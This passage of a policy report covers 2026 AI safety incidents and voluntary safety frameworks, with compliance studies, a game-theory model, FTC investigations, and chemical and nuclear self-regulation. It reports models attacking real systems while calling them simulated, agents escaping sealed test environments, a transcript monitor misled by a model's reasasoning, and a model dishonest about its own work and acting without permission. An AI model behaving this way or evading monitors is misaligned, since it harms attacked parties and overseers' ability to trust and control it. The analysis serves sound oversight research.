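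The incidents also bear on whether refusals will hold. Mythos 5 went on attacking real systems while it described them as simulated, and the state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had told Claude that they were testing defences. A model that readily dismisses signs that its targets are real is especially useful to attackers who use that trick. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on permission. In replays, it engaged with the real company's site about 69% of the time. That fell to 23% when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they put a firmer notice in the user's instructions. A criminal writes those instructions and can just as easily include a false claim of permission. Anthropic did not test this, so how much it would help an attacker is unknown.

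Both companies point out that the models ran without the safeguards used in their commercial products. The incidents therefore show what may happen if those safeguards fail or someone removes them, but not how often a customer could get the same results.

### Safeguards that tolerate surprises

A developer may not need to predict a model's behaviour at all. Engineers often make systems safe without knowing which part will fail. A fuse works whether the fault is in the kettle or the toaster. A developer can similarly keep the damage from an unexpected action small by limiting what an agent can access, giving it credentials that expire, capping its spending, requiring a person to approve irreversible steps and having separate systems check its work.

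The 2026 incidents give this view considerable support. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to containment, monitoring and its practices for outside evaluators. The company now has monitors that halt a run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning.

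Anthropic also checked which of its existing systems would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July:

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking classifiers for released models | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, which screens each action before it happens | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 55% of actions | Denies 7% of actions |
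| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions | Raises a flag, probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

A single flag from the classifiers can end a session, so they would have stopped all three exercises. They are effective partly because they are so strict. They would have flagged the opening instructions of each exercise, and Anthropic leaves them off during hacking tests because they flag too much. They would also block a security consultant doing legitimate work.

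The transcript monitor shows how safeguards can fail together. The monitor, itself an AI model, treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5's written reasoning firmly described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks pass all three. But if 2% of attacks involve a false explanation that gets past all three checks, about 2.1% get through, 21 times as many. Developers can reduce this danger by making the checks different, for instance by showing one of them only the model's actions and not its explanations.

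Access limits also depend on prediction. A developer that relies on containment has to predict what a model is able to break, rather than what it will try. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of a sealed environment through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Predicting capability may be easier than predicting conduct, because capability tests are more mature, but it gets harder with each more capable model.

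Some of these protections do nothing against misuse because they depend on the user's goodwill. If Claude Code's auto mode denies three actions in a row, it prompts the user to decide whether to approve. This helps an engineer whose agent has strayed, but an extortionist would simply approve. Only checks that the developer or someone else controls can stop him, and he avoids those if he runs an open-weight model on his own machine.

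## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Under a voluntary framework, a developer runs its safeguards because it said it would. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers keep these commitments, since most of the evidence comes from the companies. Researchers have still scored companies' compliance, and since 2025 several companies have publicly reinterpreted or rewritten their commitments.

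### Scoring the 2023 White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It covers the eight commitments of the 2023 White House pledge, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator with enough supporting evidence. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

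The average company earned 52% of the points (other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%). OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

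Several of the indicators bear on misuse or on telling others about it:

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| States which uses of the model are inappropriate | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams for all the risks the pledge lists | 2 |
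| Empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse | 2 |

Almost every company told customers which uses were prohibited, but only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority to enforce those rules effectively.

Companies also averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A year after the pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that the reward programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that such a programme arguably still complied because the commitment was so vague.

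The pledge didn't cover telling the police or a victim about misuse, so none of the 30 indicators does either, and a company could have scored 100% without ever doing it.

### What the scores leave open

The study measures published evidence of compliance, which can overstate or understate actual compliance. It counts a lack of published evidence as failure, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well has good reason to keep its methods secret, since publishing them could help thieves, so the 17% may be too low.

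A company can earn a point for a document or a membership that doesn't show what it does in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic got their points for sharing information with the government because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, but those agreements don't show whether either company reports misuse. Meta got a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images also earned points for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which is how Palantir got four of its 11 points.

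The scoring also required a lot of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations, whereas two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledge. It's hard to say, for example, when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so without the pledge, because reporting capabilities also advertises the models.

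Finally, the evidence is old. It ends before the Tumbler Ridge shooting and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Scorecards from 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a newer ranking, the AI Safety Index. Seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats. The index also found that companies had reversed earlier red lines, including bans on military use.

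Anthropic came first, but the panel criticised its military work, including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's model. He added that even using it in the strike would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

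The institute's experts grade companies partly on their policies, whereas FAR.AI, a research organisation, attacked the safeguards. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood the attacks, while those from Google and xAI each failed for under $300. Google had come third of 16 in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two studies are well over a year apart and cover different models, but the contrast suggests that a company's documentation is a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. Tests like FAR.AI's seem more useful for judging promises about misuse, though they don't measure whether a company reports what it finds.

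### How companies changed their frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical risk. It said that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The post-mitigation score was a model's rating after OpenAI had applied its safeguards. In April 2025 the company added an exception, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

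The same revision removed persuasion from the capabilities that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. That may be a sensible division of labour, but a model's skill at propaganda no longer affects whether it can be released under the framework.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Jared Kaplan, then Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

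Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his account implies that a strict promise can distort the tests it depends on, at least when the company that made it also runs the tests. The policy no longer obliges Anthropic to pause, though the company can still choose to, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model.

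Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such changes, and also describes three cases in which a company kept the wording of its framework and did something that seems to conflict with it:

| Company | What its framework said | What it did | Its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty | A week later, in 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding |
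| Google | It would evaluate an update that brought a material increase in performance | In February 2026 it released an update that more than doubled a reasoning score, and pointed to evaluations of the earlier model | The update ran on the earlier model, and Google had also done additional evaluations |
| OpenAI | A model rated "High" in cybersecurity needed safeguards against misalignment | In February 2026 it released such a model, with measures that its own report said might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods |

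The xAI case looks worst, since the framework was a week old and the number was clear. The other two cases depend on how one reads the framework, and readers who distrust the Midas Project may side with the companies. But no independent body could decide which reading was right before release, so each company acted on its own. None of the three cases concerns how a company monitors customers or reports misuse, and the frameworks contain few commitments on either.

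### Staff warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the day Greg Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI, *The New York Times* reported that the company had ignored warnings from its staff. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of the article. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

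A longer Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes the company's response. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI takes all security reports seriously, has internal channels for them and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI had decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because researchers had raised safety concerns, so such warnings sometimes change the company's decisions.

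Some outside researchers described worse treatment. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI about a way into its systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, belittled the researchers' efforts but later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, says the report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. The company had the reward programme that the 2023 pledge called for, but Wardle's account suggests it worked poorly for researchers without connections.

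The *Times* saw the emails, so the exchange is fairly well established. It is less clear that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the break-in. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These accounts suggest a lasting habit of putting speed first, although they come largely from unnamed people who were unhappy with it.

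Nobody has shown that OpenAI's executives broke a specific promise. The company's commitments did not say how closely it had to monitor a test, so executives were free to prioritize the release date over closer monitoring.

### Competition as a two-company game

Kaplan and the executives who answered the emails gave commercial reasons, and a simple game shows how such reasons can lead companies to break even sincere promises. Suppose two companies have each promised to hold a new model back until its misuse filters are ready. Each has business worth 5 in invented units, and keeping the promise costs 1. If only one company breaks its promise, it takes 3 units of business from the other. Each broken promise also leads to misuse that costs each company 2 through scandals and stricter regulation.

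| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps its promise | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 6 |
| A breaks its promise | A gets 6, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Companies A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps its promise, A gets 6 by breaking its own and 4 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 by breaking its own and −1 by keeping it. A gains 2 by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break their promises and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had kept them.

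The gain of 2 consists of the cost saved (1), plus the business won or kept (3), minus the damage the company does to itself (2). Changing any of these can change the outcome:

- A penalty of more than 2 makes keeping the promise the better choice. If the authorities catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 4.
- If customers care enough about safety that less than 1 unit of business moves, no penalty is needed.
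- If courts make companies pay for more of the harm, so that breaking the promise costs a company over 4 instead of 2, it will also keep the promise.

California's law requires big developers to follow their published frameworks and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, which means the company earned $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine of this size can embarrass a company, but it makes little financial difference.

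Facing the same choice repeatedly can help companies keep their promises without any law. Suppose two companies make this choice with every new model, and each keeps its promise until the other breaks one, then never cooperates again. Breaking the promise yields 6 once and 1 in every later round, compared with 4 in every round for keeping it. If a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the promise is at least as good when 4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 6 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which gives *d* ≥ 0.4. If the other company notices only after two rounds, breaking the promise yields 6 twice and the condition becomes *d* ≥ 0.63. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when companies can't see what their rivals do. It also fails if a company believes that the next model will decide the race, because later rounds then hardly matter.

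OpenAI's 2025 exception resembles this strategy, since the company keeps its requirements as long as others have comparable safeguards. Such a condition can deter cheating between two companies, but among six or more, the least careful company can give all the others an excuse to relax their own requirements.

The game may underestimate how often real companies would keep their promises. Many business customers want a model that criminals can't easily turn against them, so a developer known for safety may gain business by keeping its promises. Competition also doesn't explain every lapse. Telling the police about a dangerous user, for instance, would hardly delay a product. The argument is strongest for promises to delay or withhold a model, which are also the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened.

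### When a promise acquires legal force

A company can become legally answerable for a voluntary promise it makes in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US national consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, explains how the law could apply to AI safety. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For example, a developer that sells an agent as "isolated" could violate Section 5 if the agent can reach the open internet, even if nobody at the company meant to lie.

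The FTC has long treated privacy policies this way. It accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy and obtained an order against the company in 2012. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that order. This sequence is typical because the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, which officials say was before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that the investigation became public on 30 September, one day after the White House accord. On 14 October the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson confirmed, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

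In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the FTC asked AI companies for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Investigators can use the marketing and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. The FTC also plans to ask for information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

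On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies have received such demands too, but that the agency has not named the companies. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

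### The limits of consumer law

The FTC has made no finding yet, and it has not said which products it is investigating or whether it suspects deception, unfairness or both. It would probably have an easier case over privacy than over misuse. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted to outside websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, and those users are consumers with a direct complaint. But if an extortionist uses a model to help attack a hospital, the hospital may never have bought the model or read anything the developer said about safety, so it is hard to argue that the developer deceived it.

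The FTC could call a practice unfair without pointing to a false claim. But it would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. General anxiety about AI would not be enough. A developer could also reply that a criminal caused the injury and that its model helps millions of other people.

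Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the White House accord. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. If companies come to believe the FTC picks its targets for political reasons, they will have less reason to think keeping their promises protects them.

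A more basic problem is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Compare three statements that a developer might publish:

| Hypothetical promise | What someone would have to prove to show that it was false |
| --- | --- |
| "We report every credible threat to the police within 24 hours." | One missing or late report |
| "We aim to report serious threats promptly." | That the company was not really trying |
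| "We may share information with the authorities where appropriate." | Almost impossible to prove |

A cautious lawyer would choose the last statement, which is also the least useful to the police and to victims. Anthropic's response to the California law suggests this concern is realistic. The company endorsed the law, but shortly before it took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them. A company may have good reasons to keep a legal document short, especially when its methods change every few months, but the law now covers the weaker text, while the more detailed promises remain voluntary.

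Promising less also carries risks for a company. Business customers may ask why a safeguard has disappeared from the contract, and groups like the Midas Project publicise the changes. New wording protects a company only from the day it appears, so the FTC can still pursue the company over a deleted claim that was false when customers relied on it.

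## What voluntary frameworks achieve without a legal duty

A voluntary commitment can change what a company does while it is in force, even though the company is free to rewrite it. Supporters of self-governance argue that such commitments have made AI safer sooner than any legislature could have. In 2026 developers restricted, scrapped or delayed powerful models although no law required them to. Those decisions are a fair test of the argument, as is the record of two older industries that tried to regulate themselves.

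### The case for self-governance

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is probably the best-known defender of self-governance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and the others come under pressure to match it. Part of the pressure comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

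That is one executive's account of his own strategy, but the spread of frontier safety frameworks gives it some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's. By February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had also published frameworks, according to *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025). The Seoul pledge had set a deadline for that month, so imitation explains only part of the spread. Competition can also lower safety standards, as OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals shows.

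Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. When Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February 2026, a regulator could have learned what the models could do only by asking Anthropic or running its own tests. Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, adds that it's hard to write good rules for harms that nobody has studied well. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects.

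A company can also change its rules within weeks. The European Union's AI Act already applied to Mythos when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, but regulators could not enforce the relevant provisions until August. But the same flexibility allowed companies to drop promises that had become inconvenient.

Voluntary commitments can reach foreign developers more easily than statutes can. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which no American law could have made it do. A voluntary commitment is much weaker than a law, but it is the most that a foreign government can get from some developers.

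Finally, existing laws still apply where AI governance is voluntary. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission applied a 1991 law on robocalls and fined the consultant $6 million. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they may also consider what careful companies usually do. A safeguard that one developer chose to adopt could then become a standard that other companies have to meet, even if they never promised it. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may test this.

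Wildeford regards voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to law, but others see more lasting value in them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

### From company policy to statute

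The frontier safety framework itself is the clearest case of a company practice that became law:

| Date | Step | Who must have a framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| May 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies, by promise |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | The largest developers, by law |
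| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | The largest developers, by law |

California's more ambitious first attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed safety evaluations, required developers to build a "kill switch" into their models, and allowed the attorney general to sue when a model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 instead required companies to publish a framework and follow it, which the leading ones were already doing.

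This supports Wildeford's view that practices are easier to put into law once companies have shown they work. He compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their trade associations and the government later built on them. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) writes that Amodei counts Anthropic's part in SB 53 among nine decisions that he says made AI safer but hurt the company commercially.

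But state law adopted the form of the companies' policies and let the companies decide the content. Just Security's April 2026 article *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither state law requires substantive safeguards or lets a regulator halt a release. California's law also focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below both thresholds.

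The passage into law took a little over two years, which is fast for legislation but slow compared with the pace of AI development. Wildeford worries that the aviation route takes decades and that AI may develop too quickly for it. The use of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, is a newer practice that is moving faster. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit them and committed Anthropic to doing so. The White House accord later that month advocated similar steps, and in November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. No legislature has yet adopted the proposal.

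### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that could use it for defence. The members included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and more than 40 others, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic committed $100 million to support their work and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. It also published a 244-page description of the model, the first time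 it had done so for a model that most customers could not buy.

Models of this class became generally available in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin quotes Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had about two months with Mythos before the general release, and about six before Anthropic said a foreign model nearly matched it at this.

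Anthropic's restriction of access to Mythos is the best example of a voluntary decision that dealt with misuse. Anthropic recognised that criminals could use the model, gave defenders a head start and bore a commercial cost. How much the head start helped depends on how many of the discovered flaws software makers repaired. Within weeks, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to the model despite the restriction.

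### OpenAI's scrapped release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

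Here OpenAI's testing did what a safety framework is supposed to do. Researchers found a problem before release, and managers stopped the release even though the model was better at long tasks and at writing. But the problem was the model's own conduct, and nothing suggests that OpenAI acted because criminals might use the model.

OpenAI was also under pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement came the day before the White House meeting. It was still voluntary, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without a president watching. Some of the incidents had happened in June, but OpenAI did not disclose them until late September.

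### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Better security also helps against misuse, since stolen weights come without safeguards.

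Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

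A shorter delay can have more effect if a company repeats it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this policy as progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at 37 days. These are all forecasts about technology that does not exist yet, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the exact numbers.

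The estimate of two to three days also measures only part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the company will use the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, but if it does, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

At the same time, Anthropic took a step more directly relevant to misuse by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish restraint.

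### Why goodwill may not be enough

Just Security welcomed Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos but warned that no regulator could have demanded it, and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. People were therefore "relieved—rather than protected". The next developer with such a model might decide that rapid release is right, or publish the weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model.

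One careless developer is enough to allow misuse, so this argument holds even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all six would do so would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A law could raise that figure, if enforced, by making the most reluctant company behave more like the others.

Just Security probably underestimated what a government could do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that export controls later made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only with the government's approval. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to sell at home.

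Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen had a similar reaction to OpenAI's decision. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, quotes him as saying that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had also asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to his questions.

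Many people inside the companies agree that voluntary measures have limits. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In an essay that June, Amodei, a prominent defender of self-governance, wrote that earlier measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He now presents self-governance as a complement to law.

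### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Three decisions by two companies are too few to show how voluntary programmes work in general, but the chemical industry provides a much larger sample. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and Americans' opinion of the whole industry fell. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded by requiring all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

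The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Like the frontier safety frameworks, they required companies to have procedures but let them set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Members assessed their own progress every year with no outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

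King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced pollution faster than non-members. They used reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The comparison took four steps:

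1. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amount of each that a company may spill before it has to take emergency action. A pound of a chemical with a limit of one pound counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a limit of 5,000 pounds.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would be expected to emit.
3. They scored each facility on how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate, and averaged the scores of each company's facilities.
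4. They compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from one year to the next.

Members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. However, that method can detect an effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

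Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the period, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from companies outside Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than before. Without comparing members with non-members, the association could easily have credited the programme for the overall fall. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen" that made poor performers look like good ones. They also mention that the programme may have helped indirectly by turning critics' attention to non-members.

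The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and the models explain only a small part of the variation between companies. The data also do not cover accidents, which some of the codes were supposed to prevent.

In 2002 the industry said it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The research directly helped improve Responsible Care, according to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Outside criticism backed by good data led to improvements that ten years of self-assessment had not produced.

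### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, as a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter had recommended. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, considers it a surprising success. Much of the explanation, as the title suggests, is that operators understood after Three Mile Island that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

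The institute sends teams to inspect each plant against common performance standards. The teams include experienced operators from other plants, who know where to look for problems. Ellis, a retired admiral who ran the institute, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, pressure from the industry, insurance rates and confidentiality. Confidentiality presumably helps because operators speak more openly when the findings stay private.

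Insurance makes membership much less voluntary than it sounds. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators in effect insure one another against a major accident. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside the institute would be nearly impossible to insure.

The institute is also backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the institute itself has no legal authority over operators. But King and Lenox report that it twice showed the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

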